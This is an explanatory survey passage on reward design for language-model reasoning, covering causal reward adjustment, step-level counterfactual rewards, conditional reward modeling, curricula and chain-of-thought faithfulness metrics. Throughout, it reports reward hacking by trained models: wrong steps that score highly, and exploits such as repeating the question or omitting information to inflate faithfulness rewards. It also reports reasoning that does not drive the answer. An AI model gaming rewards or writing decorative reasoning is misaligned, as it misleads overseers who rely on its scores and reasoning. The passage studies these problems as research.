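A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. Rain, for example, causes both open umbrellas and wet pavement. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to process reward models. In its causal graph, $X$ is the reasoning, $Y$ is its score, and $Z$ is a feature unrelated to correctness, such as a stock phrase. The arrow from $Z$ to $X$ means that the feature shapes how the model writes the reasoning. The arrow from $Z$ to $Y$ means that the people or programs labeling the training data gave higher scores to steps with this feature.

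A process reward model trained on such labels learns the average score of steps like the one it sees:

$$E[Y\mid X]=\sum_z E[Y\mid X,Z=z]\,P(Z=z\mid X)$$

*Backdoor adjustment* replaces the last term with how common the feature is overall:

$$E[Y\mid do(X)]=\sum_z E[Y\mid X,Z=z]\,P(Z=z)$$

Suppose $Z$ has two values, textbook phrasing and plain phrasing, which are equally common overall. The table uses invented scores for two steps from the Curie example.

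| Step | Score with textbook phrasing | Score with plain phrasing | Chance of textbook phrasing | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie grew up in Kraków | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Curie grew up in Warsaw | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Before the adjustment, the false step scores higher than the true step because it usually comes in textbook phrasing. Its adjusted score is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60, which is lower than the true step's adjusted score.

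The adjustment works only if the score still contains some information about correctness. Song and colleagues motivate the adjustment with an extreme case where the score is close to 1 when the feature is present and close to 0 when it is absent. With equal weights, every step would then get an adjusted score of about 0.5, whether or not it is correct.

Real training data don't label the confounders, so the method looks for them inside the process reward model. Song and colleagues collected the model's internal activity on more than 190,000 reasoning steps and trained a *sparse autoencoder* for each layer. This is a network that rewrites the activity as a combination of many features, with a penalty that pushes most of them toward zero. They then labeled steps by hand as "reward hacking" if the step was wrong but scored highly, and as normal otherwise. For each feature $j$, they compared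 its average activation $\mu$ in the two groups:

$$t_j=\frac{\mu_{1,j}-\mu_{0,j}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{1,j}/n_1+\sigma^2_{0,j}/n_0}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance within a group and $n$ is the number of steps in it. The method keeps features with $t_j$ above 4 or below −4. To adjust a step's score, it sets these features to a range of typical values, has the process reward model score each version, and weights the scores by how common each value is in the data.

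This procedure doesn't establish that the chosen features are confounders. The causal argument requires the features to be unrelated to correctness, but every step in the first group is wrong, while the second group includes all the correct steps. A feature that responds to errors could therefore pass the test, and averaging over it would discard useful information. The labels may also contain mistakes, since two of the paper's additional examples of reward hacking, as printed, are correct solutions with correct answers.

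Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores to guide a beam search, which repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps the highest-scoring ones (four in the main tests). They tried three policy models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and two process reward models. Adjusting the scores raised average accuracy from 57.3 to 60.2 percent on the competition problems in MATH and from 77.9 to 79.5 percent on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Accuracy improved for all 12 combinations of policy, reward model and benchmark, by 0.3 to 3.6 percentage points.

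Changing the selected features lowered the scores of reward-hacking steps by about 0.04 on average, while changing random features had almost no effect. This is a small correction for wrong steps that can score above 0.8.

Song and colleagues did not use the method in training, so their experiments don't show whether a policy trained on the adjusted score would learn to exploit new features. In the version published at AAAI 2026, they present the method as a way to improve accuracy without changing the policy or retraining the process reward model.

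### Does length cause the reasoning?

Song and colleagues list step length among their possible confounders, but in Zheng and colleagues' graph, the step determines its length, and length then affects the score. Length is then a *mediator*, a variable on the path from cause to effect, and backdoor adjustment does not apply to mediators. Zheng and colleagues' version seems more natural, since the words of a step determine its length exactly.

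Nobody can observe the same text at two lengths. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe the comparison they want, with correctness removed and length unchanged. They approximate it by training a second network to estimate the part of the score related to length, then subtracting that estimate and a direct penalty for each token.

In their main test, Zheng and colleagues used the corrected scores to select one of 16 solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Average accuracy on two sets of math problems rose from 57.9 to 61.5 percent, and the selected solutions were 41 percent shorter. A length penalty alone reached 58.2 percent, so most of the gain came from the rest of the method. They also used the corrected score as a GRPO reward and report that the policy became more accurate and wrote less. They did not test whether it fabricated less.

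### Rewarding steps with a stable effect

An earlier method added causal effects to supervised fine-tuning. A *treatment effect* is the difference between an outcome with a treatment and the outcome without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CSCE*, treated a reasoning step as the treatment and the resulting change in the problem's state as the outcome. Their loss was

$$\text{imitation loss}-\alpha\,|\text{mean effect}|+\beta\,\text{variance of the effect}$$

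This favors effects that are large and consistent. Because of the absolute value, a harmful effect counts as much as a helpful one, so the model has to learn the right direction from the imitation loss. Llama-2-7B solved 76 percent of six-step block-stacking problems with the treatment-effect terms in the loss and 44 percent without them. The paper describes the method as reducing "causal hallucinations," but its experiments measured only task success and speed.

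Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, use a similar pair of aims in reinforcement learning. Their method, Group Causal Counterfactual Policy Optimization, instructs the model to mark off its reasoning steps with tags. It takes the internal vector $u$ at the end of each step, slightly disturbs it $M$ times, and measures how the probabilities of the possible answers change. If $q$ is the original set of probabilities and $q_m$ is the set after disturbance $m$, the reward for the step is

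$$R=\frac1M\sum_m e^{-\|q-q_m\|^2/\tau}+0.9\cdot\frac1M\sum_m\frac{\|u_m\|^2}{\|u\|^2+\varepsilon}$$

where $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The first term rewards a stable effect on the answer. The second is meant to keep the step informative, since an empty remark could also be stable, but it measures only how much of the vector's length survives the disturbance.

Suppose a step gives the Vistula a probability of 0.8 and the Seine 0.2. If a disturbance changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With $\tau$ = 0.1, the stability term is about 0.82. If the disturbance instead swaps the two original probabilities, the squared distance is 0.72 and the term is almost zero.

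This reward doesn't compare the step with the evidence. The false step "Curie grew up in Kraków" could point to the Vistula as strongly as "Curie grew up in Warsaw," and would then be just as stable. Confident fabrications may score well for the same reason.

The algorithm combines these step rewards with an outcome reward of 1 or 0. For a response with $L$ steps, a token in a step with reward $R$ gets

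$$r_t=w_t\left(\frac{R_{\text{outcome}}}{L}+0.8R\right),\qquad A_t=\hat A\,\frac{r_t}{\bar r}$$

The weight $w_t$ is larger for tokens to which the policy assigned low probability, and the weights within each step add up to 1. $\bar r$ is the average of $r_t$ over the response, leaving out extreme values. GRPO compares these averages across the group to get the response's advantage $\hat A$, and the last formula divides it among the tokens.

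Wang, Guo and colleagues want good steps to earn credit even when the answer is wrong. But $r_t$ is never negative, so a token's advantage can never have the opposite sign to $\hat A$. A good step in a wrong response therefore earns credit only if the whole response scores above the group's average. If the response scores below average, the formula penalizes better steps more. Suppose two equally long steps have combined scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and $\hat A$ is −1. Their tokens get average advantages of −1.5 and −0.5, so the better step gets three times the penalty.

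Even so, the method did better than GRPO on all three models in the main comparison. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of math problems. GCPO, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, was the strongest competitor.

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | GCPO (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60.3 | 60.7 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.3 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 55.9 |
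| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 71.8 |

The method took about 1.2 times as much computation as GRPO. These results show more correct answers, not fewer false steps.

The paper also proves that a policy with the highest possible reward recovers the true causal variables behind the reasoning. The proof assumes that the disturbances cover the directions irrelevant to the task and leave the relevant ones alone. Nobody can observe which directions are which in a language model, so it is hard to know whether the theorem applies. Disturbing an internal vector is also different from changing the written reasoning, so a stable effect doesn't show that the text is causally important.

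### Linking each step to the final answer

*Conditional Reward Modeling* (CRM), introduced by Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, makes each step's score depend on the steps before it. A process reward model estimates $h(t)$, the chance that the reasoning first goes wrong at step $t$, given that it was sound until then. The chance that it is still sound after step $t$ is the product

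$$S(t)=(1-h(1))(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(t))$$

The reward for step $t$ is $\log(1-h(t))$. These rewards sum to $\log S$ for the whole response, where $S$ is the estimated chance of a correct answer. This is the potential-based shaping described earlier, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential.

If the three steps of the Curie response that ends with the Seine have $h$ values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, the chance of a correct answer is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 0.17. The steps' rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −1.61, so the last step receives nearly all of the penalty. Because a reward can never be positive, adding filler steps cannot raise the total.

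But CRM, like Math-Shepherd's labels, can miss false steps in a response with a correct answer. Training on such a response raises $S$ and therefore lowers $h$ at every step, including a false one such as "Curie grew up in Kraków."

Zhang and colleagues used CRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems, with and without a check of the final answer. The table compares CRM with an ordinary process reward model (PRM); PQM, which learns to rank steps; and PURE, which scores a response by its worst step. The averages are across the paper's six test sets.

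| Reward | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of six sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PQM | 13.3 | 36.6 |
| PURE | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| CRM | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Answer check alone | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| PURE with answer check | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| CRM with answer check | 33.3 | 49.7 |

CRM alone did better on average than the answer check alone. It didn't need known answers while training the policy, but the labels for its process reward model came from Math-Shepherd, which does use known answers. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so CRM got 13 right. When the researchers added the answer check, its score dropped 10 points, or three problems.

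CRM involves no intervention, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as capturing causal relationships between steps. It estimates how likely a correct answer is given the text so far, so the estimate can depend on the text's length and style. If confident phrasing predicted correct answers in the training data, CRM could learn to reward it. Song and colleagues consider this kind of estimate confounded.

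CRM's success also depends largely on labels that mark the first reasoning error. In one test, CRM chose among 128 solutions to each competition problem and reached 56.6 percent accuracy, compared with 54.6 percent for an ordinary process reward model. Without those labels, CRM reached only 38.2 percent, below the 44.8 percent achieved by choosing the most common answer.

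## How are chain-of-thought examples and curricula combined with these rewards?

Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of written reasoning before applying rewards, because a reward can only reinforce reasoning that the model already produces. Many also use a *curriculum*, which selects or orders the training questions by difficulty. Both methods can raise accuracy considerably, but fewer studies measure their effect on hallucination. The few experiments that isolate the effect of question order have mixed results, and almost all of them measure only accuracy.

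### What imitation can and cannot teach

The examples typically come from a larger model, and developers often keep only those with the right final answer. This filter would keep the Kraków response, and fine-tuning on it would make "Kraków" more likely, because the loss treats every token of an example as correct.

Well-chosen examples can still reduce some false steps. In *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, Zhao and Yan fine-tuned small models to judge whether a text presents one event as the cause of another. Before fine-tuning, the models answered yes for almost every pair. Zhao and Yan define the causal hallucination rate as accuracy on pairs with a causal link minus accuracy on pairs without one. The table shows how this rate changed when Qwen2.5-1.5B was fine-tuned on different kinds of example reasoning.

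| Example reasoning | Average length (tokens) | Causal hallucination rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.6 |
| Short explanations from Qwen2.5-7B | 242 | 59.8 |
| Longer explanations from Llama3.1-8B | 317 | 34.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, prompted to explain more | 482 | 30.6 |
| The 482-token examples, rewritten by the small model | – | 24.4 |

Zhao and Yan conclude that small models learn more from long examples with fuller explanations. But the rate dropped most when a different model wrote the examples. When Llama wrote both sets, the extra length lowered the rate by only 4 points. In one case, rewriting the examples raised the rate, from 34.7 to 42.8 for the 317-token examples, apparently because the new wording was slightly less predictable to the small model.

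In the full test, the best recipe lowered the rate from 83.5 to 6.3, while training on yes-or-no labels alone lowered it only to 66.7. A rate near zero doesn't by itself show good performance, since a model that guessed at random would score zero. The trained model still asserted a cause for 37.1 percent of the pairs that had none, down from 88.8 percent. Its accuracy on genuine causal pairs, calculated from the paper's averages, fell from 94.7 to 69.1 percent. Some of the improvement therefore came from answering "no" more often. The study used no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what rewards would add.

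Imitation can also fail on questions harder than the examples. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained models on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles, then tested them on problems that needed more reasoning. GRPO generally improved accuracy on these problems if the model already had some ability. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes made a model score lower than it had before the training.

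### When a group teaches nothing

Reinforcement learning has a different limit, which is that no reward can reinforce "Warsaw" if no sampled response contains it. The Pass@K dispute described earlier is about how much this restricts what a model can learn. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study that found the largest gains on questions just beyond what the model could already solve.

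Difficulty matters so much partly because, with an outcome reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. If each response has an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance that a group of eight contains both kinds is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

For *p* = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.05⁸ − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34, so about two thirds of the groups are wasted. For *p* = 0.5, it is about 0.99. The formula is symmetric, so the same share of groups is wasted whether the model gets a question right 5 percent or 95 percent of the time.

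| Chance of a right answer | Useful groups of 4 (%) | Useful groups of 8 (%) | Useful groups of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 47 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 18.5 | 33.7 | 96 |
| 0.50 | 87.5 | 99.2 | almost 100 |

Larger groups make many hard questions useful for training but take proportionally more computation. A developer also has to estimate *p* for each question separately. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its average is 50 percent, but no group is useful.

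"Useful" here means only that the rewards differ. The Curie group with two right answers met that condition, but its update still favored Kraków.

### What step rewards add to these groups

Step rewards can give different scores to responses that reach the same final verdict. *KnowRL* (2025), for example, adds a score for the factual accuracy of the reasoning to the GRPO reward. Whether this added score provides a training signal in a particular group depends on the reward formula.

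*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 if both the answer and the reasoning match a reference, 0.2 if only the answer does, and 0 if the answer is wrong. If all eight responses to the Curie question correctly end with the Vistula, but one wrongly goes through Kraków, the mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.26. The Kraków response then gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whereas an outcome reward would give all eight an advantage of zero. If all eight answers are wrong, the advantages are zero under this reward too.

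The same is true of Nie and colleagues' reward, which gives every sentence −1 when the answer is wrong, although their resampling may produce a right answer. Gui and colleagues' sentence weights don't help in either case, because they multiply an advantage that is already zero.

Li and Ng's FSPO adds the average verdict to the reward, so it provides a signal even when every answer is wrong. But as in the earlier Curie group, that signal can also reinforce a wrong answer.

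### Hints for questions that are too hard

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, create a training signal by helping the model reach a right answer. For the first 15 percent of training, the model works alone. After that, if every response to a persistently difficult question fails, the algorithm adds a hint to the prompt. It first gives the concept needed, then an outline of the solution, then a concrete calculation. It stops at the first hint that produces a right answer and replaces one of the failed responses with the successful one. In a group of eight, the new response would get an advantage of +2.65.

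The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on seven sets of math problems to 50.9 percent, compared with 45.2 percent for GRPO. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, it scored 43.3 percent and GRPO scored 30.0, a difference of four problems. The researchers report the best checkpoint from each run, which can inflate scores on such small tests. Hints also helped R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from example reasoning. Its score rose from 47.7 percent to 50.6 with GRPO and to 53.6 with hints.

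Giving less help worked better. Supplying only the most concrete hints lowered the 7B model's average to 48.4 percent, and giving hints from the start of training lowered it by about 9 percent in relative terms.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also filtered the questions by difficulty. They dropped the easiest, kept the hardest and sampled half of those in between. This raised the average over five test sets from 48.4 to 51.3 percent with hints, but only from 43.9 to 44.1 percent with GRPO. Harder questions seem to help mainly when the training method can learn from failed groups.

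*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses an RL-trained model instead of written hints. In each group of 16 responses, that model replaces some tokens in one response where its prediction differs strongly from the policy's choice. The update includes that response only if its answer is correct.

Both methods check final answers, and their experiments measure accuracy. A hint that gives away a calculation could let a model reach the right answer without justifying the other steps, and the model would receive the same reward.

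### Does the order of the questions matter?

Training on a mix of easy and hard problems can produce an easy-to-hard progression without a schedule. Huang, Wen and colleagues call this an *implicit curriculum*. In their simplified model, a problem requires a chain of operations, and the chance of solving it is roughly the chance of getting one step right raised to the power of the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves 59 percent of five-step problems but only 2.5 percent of 35-step ones. If practice on the short problems raises its per-step accuracy to 98 percent, it solves 90 percent of the short problems and 49 percent of the long ones.

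The long problems then start to produce useful groups. But if they are too much harder than the short problems, the model masters the short ones, and these stop providing much signal before it can solve any long ones.

In a multiplication experiment using GRPO with eight responses per question, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90 percent accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. With only five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. Training on a mixture of nearby lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, made longer problems solvable one after another, but accuracy on the hardest problems stayed at zero when the lengths were far apart, such as three, six and nine digits.

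The theory is of little help with fabrication because it assumes that wrong steps almost never lead to the right final answer, which excludes cases like Kraków. This assumption nearly holds for multiplication but often fails for factual questions.

Sorting questions by difficulty may add little if a broad mixture already creates its own progression. Mordig and colleagues compared random sampling with several schedules, including easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy, for the same number of updates. They found no consistent advantage for any schedule, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. One test used word problems with at least 11 reasoning steps, while training problems of the same type had at most five. Llama3.2-1B solved 3 percent of the test problems before training, 27 percent after GRPO with random sampling and 28 percent after GRPO with an easy-to-hard schedule.

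Zhu and colleagues found that ordering training examples from easy to hard hurt performance. They trained a very small model (107 million parameters) on artificial stories about people and objects. Random mixing worked better than a three-stage easy-to-hard schedule, which worked better than a six-stage one. The researchers suggest that training on each new stage overwrites some of what the model learned before. This experiment is more relevant to false steps than the others, because they counted a response as correct only if its reasoning also matched the reference.

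By contrast, *Ladders of Thought* (2026) found that easy-to-hard training beat random order, hard-to-easy did worst, and a schedule that adapted to the model's progress did best. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) ordered code examples by similarity and found that random order usually reached about the same peak but was less stable. In one epoch, the model trained in random order generated 15 programs, none of which worked.

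### Curricula tested on hallucination

In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured hallucination directly, in answers to questions about Singaporean culture. They wanted models to use knowledge learned in English when answering in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. Their curriculum trained the models to represent a text and its translation similarly, first with sentences and then with paragraphs. The models then learned to reason and answer in English before replying in the other language. Language experts judged the replies, counting incomplete answers as hallucinations.

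| Training of Gemma-7B | Chinese (% without hallucination) | Malay (%) | Tamil (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9 | 16 | 1 |
| With reasoning in English | 48 | 55 | 38 |
| With sentence pairs as well | 68 | 62 | 55 |
| With paragraph pairs as well | 71 | 66 | 60 |

Reasoning in English accounts for an average gain of 38 points, but it also came with 3,000 extra training examples per language. Sentence pairs added about 15 points and paragraph pairs added 4. The last step turns the training into a curriculum, but it also adds data, so isolating the effect of the order would require a run with the same pairs in random order. The method uses no reinforcement learning, so it shows only what training can do before rewards are introduced.

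*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) uses a curriculum to train models that describe images. The share of one model's responses that contained hallucinations fell from 56.0 percent to 29.1 percent after the easy stage, 26.5 percent after the middle stage and 21.4 percent after the hard stage. Each stage also added more training, so here too the figures don't show that the order helped.

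Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, combined a curriculum with a reward for abstaining. They split math and coding problems into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several messages. For example, a user might ask which river flows through a city and name the city only later. A model that answers immediately has to invent the missing information. The model received a reward of 1 for answering correctly once it had every piece, or for abstaining when the user withheld some.

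Training began with complete problems, then moved to problems split into two pieces, then three, up to five. The model advanced when its average reward reached 80 percent of its reward on complete problems. In the final stage, the number of pieces varied at random. This schedule changes only the questions, while Bottman and Oblomkov's changes the size of the reward.

The researchers measured how much of its accuracy a model kept when the information arrived in pieces, and how often it abstained when it should. The share of accuracy Qwen3-8B kept rose from 62.6 to 75.1 percent, and its rate of correct abstention rose from 33.5 to 73.4 percent. Fine-tuning the same model on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised correct abstention to 49.0 percent but left the share of accuracy kept at 62.7 percent.

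Without the abstention reward, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on 17.4 percent of the unsolvable problems, less often than before training. When half the training conversations contained unsolvable problems, instead of a tenth, the model abstained on 92.8 percent of unsolvable problems but kept only 27.4 percent of its accuracy.

The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed the curriculum or changed the reward needed to advance.

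| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Steps before the final stage | Accuracy kept (%) | Correctly abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| No curriculum | 0 | 63.2 | 57.8 |
| Advance at 60 percent | 40 | 40.9 | 47.6 |
| Advance at 70 percent | 70 | 62.1 | 60.7 |
| Advance at 80 percent | 90 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| Advance at 90 percent | 470 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| Advance at 100 percent | More than 1,000 | 65.6 | 64.3 |

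The curriculum seems to help, but the runs also differ in length. The final stage lasts up to 100 steps, so the run without a curriculum had about 100 steps and the standard run about 190. Extra training can't fully explain the improvement, because the 70 percent run had about 170 steps and kept no more accuracy than the run without a curriculum. But Li, Chen and colleagues chose the 80 percent setting after comparing these scores, and the sharp changes between neighboring settings suggest that repeating the experiment could give a different result.

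## Does the model use the reasoning it writes?

A model doesn't always use the reasoning it writes. On some tasks, the probability it gives its final answer is about the same before it writes any reasoning as after, and training on outcome rewards often doesn't change this. In those cases, the steps are little evidence of how the model reached its answer, even if they look sound.

A verifier could pass every step even if the answer doesn't depend on any of them. A model that starts with a wrong answer could also write equally plausible steps to support it.

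*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this problem as a shortcut, in which information goes from the question to the answer without passing through the reasoning. A step reward can improve the written reasoning without removing this shortcut.

### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues turn their truncation test into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first $k$ tokens of its reasoning, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

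$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the model's final answer and anything else. With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The table uses invented probabilities of "the Vistula" at four points in the Curie chain.

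| Reasoning so far | Answer already settled (%) | Answer depends on the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me think." | 90 | 10 |
| "Curie grew up in" | 90 | 10 |
| "Curie grew up in Warsaw" | 90 | 50 |
| The whole chain | 95 | 95 |
| **CIR** | **0.005** | **0.36** |

The score averages over positions, so it also depends on where the decisive step comes. A chain that reaches the answer halfway and then double-checks it scores lower than one that reaches the answer in its last line. The score doesn't measure whether the steps are true.

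To measure sufficiency, the researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini. It answers once with the question and once without it. If $\hat y$ is the second model's answer, $q$ the question and $t'$ the edited reasoning, the Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) is

$$\text{SR}=\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(t')=\hat y(q,t')\big]$$

which is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ.

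This test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing. It also suits calculations better than lookup questions. For example, deleting "Vistula" from the Curie chain removes the fact that answers the question, even though the reasoning is sound.

### What outcome rewards did on 40 tasks

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with automatic answer checks. They trained on each task separately and based the reward only on the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

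Both measures held steady or rose on more than half the tasks. They rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63 percent of the other tasks. Tasks that began with low scores tended to end with low scores.

In one task, the model had to apply a list of operations to a matrix. Its accuracy improved, but its reasoning shrank to a restatement of the operations, with no intermediate matrices. Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning shrank even more on Futoshiki, a number puzzle. By the end of training, its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here," a placeholder copied from the prompt.

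The researchers suspected that the model could learn many of these tasks without reasoning, so they trained it again to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer immediately. Where either measure ended high, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate.

This fits a theoretical result in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026). In its simplified model of training, RLVR reinforces a step only to the extent that the step raises the chance of passing the final check. If the language model can get the answer without the reasoning, the reward does not favor informative reasoning.

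Results were better on harder problems. On the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

But the paper's example of this improved reasoning is wrong. The problem asks for the area of the region where *y* is at least |*x*| and at most 3 − |*x*|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), the first two of which lie outside the region, and calculated its area as 4.5. A reader could easily recover the answer from this reasoning, so it may well count as sufficient.

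### Two ways to strengthen the link

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues then chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model to imitate the reasoning, but not the final answers, in solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The table gives approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

| Expert solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
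|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples made a clear difference. Accuracy also rose, from about 30 percent without examples to between 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets. But the examples also showed the model how to solve the puzzles, so the gain may not come from the model relying more on its reasoning.

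The other remedy, which needs no expert solutions, adds either CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with the same weight as a correct answer. The CIR reward tests the written text, whereas the counterfactual step reward described earlier disturbs the model's internal vectors. To save computation, the researchers cut each chain at ten points instead of at every token.

Adding either reward generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed close to the level reached with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with a slightly smaller CIR reward gave similar accuracy. On tasks that the original model almost never solved, the extra rewards didn't reliably help it find answers.

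A model could exploit the SR reward by repeating the question in its reasoning, because the second model would then see the question both times. The researchers therefore designed a stricter test that also deletes paraphrases of the question. Sufficiency still improved, so copying the question doesn't explain the whole gain.

The rewarded reasoning contained more concrete steps and calculations, but they weren't always correct. In one example, a model trained with the SR reward had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It calculated that both possible patterns needed 10 swaps, then answered −1 because the two numbers were equal.

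### Where truncation can mislead

Cutting a reasoning chain short removes information, but it can also break the model's output format. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a likely case in a model that reasons about retrieved text in a fixed series of steps. Stopping the model after the second step lowered accuracy from 78.1 to 32.6 percent, well below the 44.7 percent average for answering without documents. The paper suggests that the model could no longer reach the markers that complete its output. A drop with this cause overstates how much the answer depended on the missing steps.

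Truncation can also understate how much the written reasoning affects the answer. A model may use its reasoning in an ordinary response but be able to reach the same answer another way when the reasoning is missing. The test would then show little change, even though the reasoning produced the original answer.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a correct chain instead of removing it, then deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the new answer was wrong in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school math, 22.3 percent on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). When they altered only numbers and operators, the rate was 64.5 percent on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic. The reasoning therefore seems to matter more on problems that are hard for the model.

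This test has its own weakness, because a model can also get the right answer by noticing and correcting the altered step, which requires processing the reasoning. The altered steps may also look unnatural, which is partly why *LIFT* (2025) includes truncation among its measures.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates that the last 15 to 30 percent of a chain of thought has negligible influence on the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds that the importance of late steps depends on the task. They are padding if the answer is already determined, but on other tasks cutting the chain at the same stage removes real computation.

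These weaknesses matter more when the score is used as a reward. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They compared training with the outcome reward alone to training that added either the CIR reward or their own method, CRoS.

| Reward | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Informative steps (%) | Accuracy on new puzzles (%) |
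|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1,890 | 52 | 41.8 |
| Outcome and CIR | 316 | 31 | 34.2 |
| Outcome and CRoS | 1,762 | 54 | 46.8 |

They argue that a model can raise its CIR by leaving out useful information. The answer is then closer to a guess, so it changes more easily wherever the chain is cut. On the two puzzle types used in training, the CIR reward lowered accuracy by only 2 points, roughly consistent with the earlier finding that it preserves accuracy. The loss on new puzzles also depended on the training data. After training on only one of the two puzzle types, the model with the CIR reward scored 43.4 percent on the new puzzles, compared with 39.2 percent for the outcome reward alone.

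CRoS keeps every step but shuffles their order:

$$F=\ell(s)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde s_j)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, $s$ is the original chain, and each $\tilde s_j$ is one of $M$ shuffled versions (two in the experiments). A large $F$ means the answer becomes less likely when the steps are out of order. The algorithm ranks the correct responses in each group by $F$ and adds between −0.3 and +0.3 to their rewards.

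Shuffling avoids the incentive to leave things out, but not all reasoning depends on order. "Curie grew up in Warsaw" and "The Vistula flows through Warsaw" support the same answer whichever comes first, so a longer chain built from such facts could score near zero even if the model needed all of them. CRoS also calculates $\ell$ with a frozen copy of the original model, so it measures how much order matters to that copy, and the model in training may behave differently.

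*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes another training method that ties a model's output more closely to its reasoning. Making the reasoning longer isn't enough to do this. In several settings, models trained with a reward for length wrote longer reasoning that was less useful for monitoring. On safety tests, the paper's method improved monitoring and shortened the reasoning.

### Does the reasoning mention a hint?

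To test whether the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, so a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

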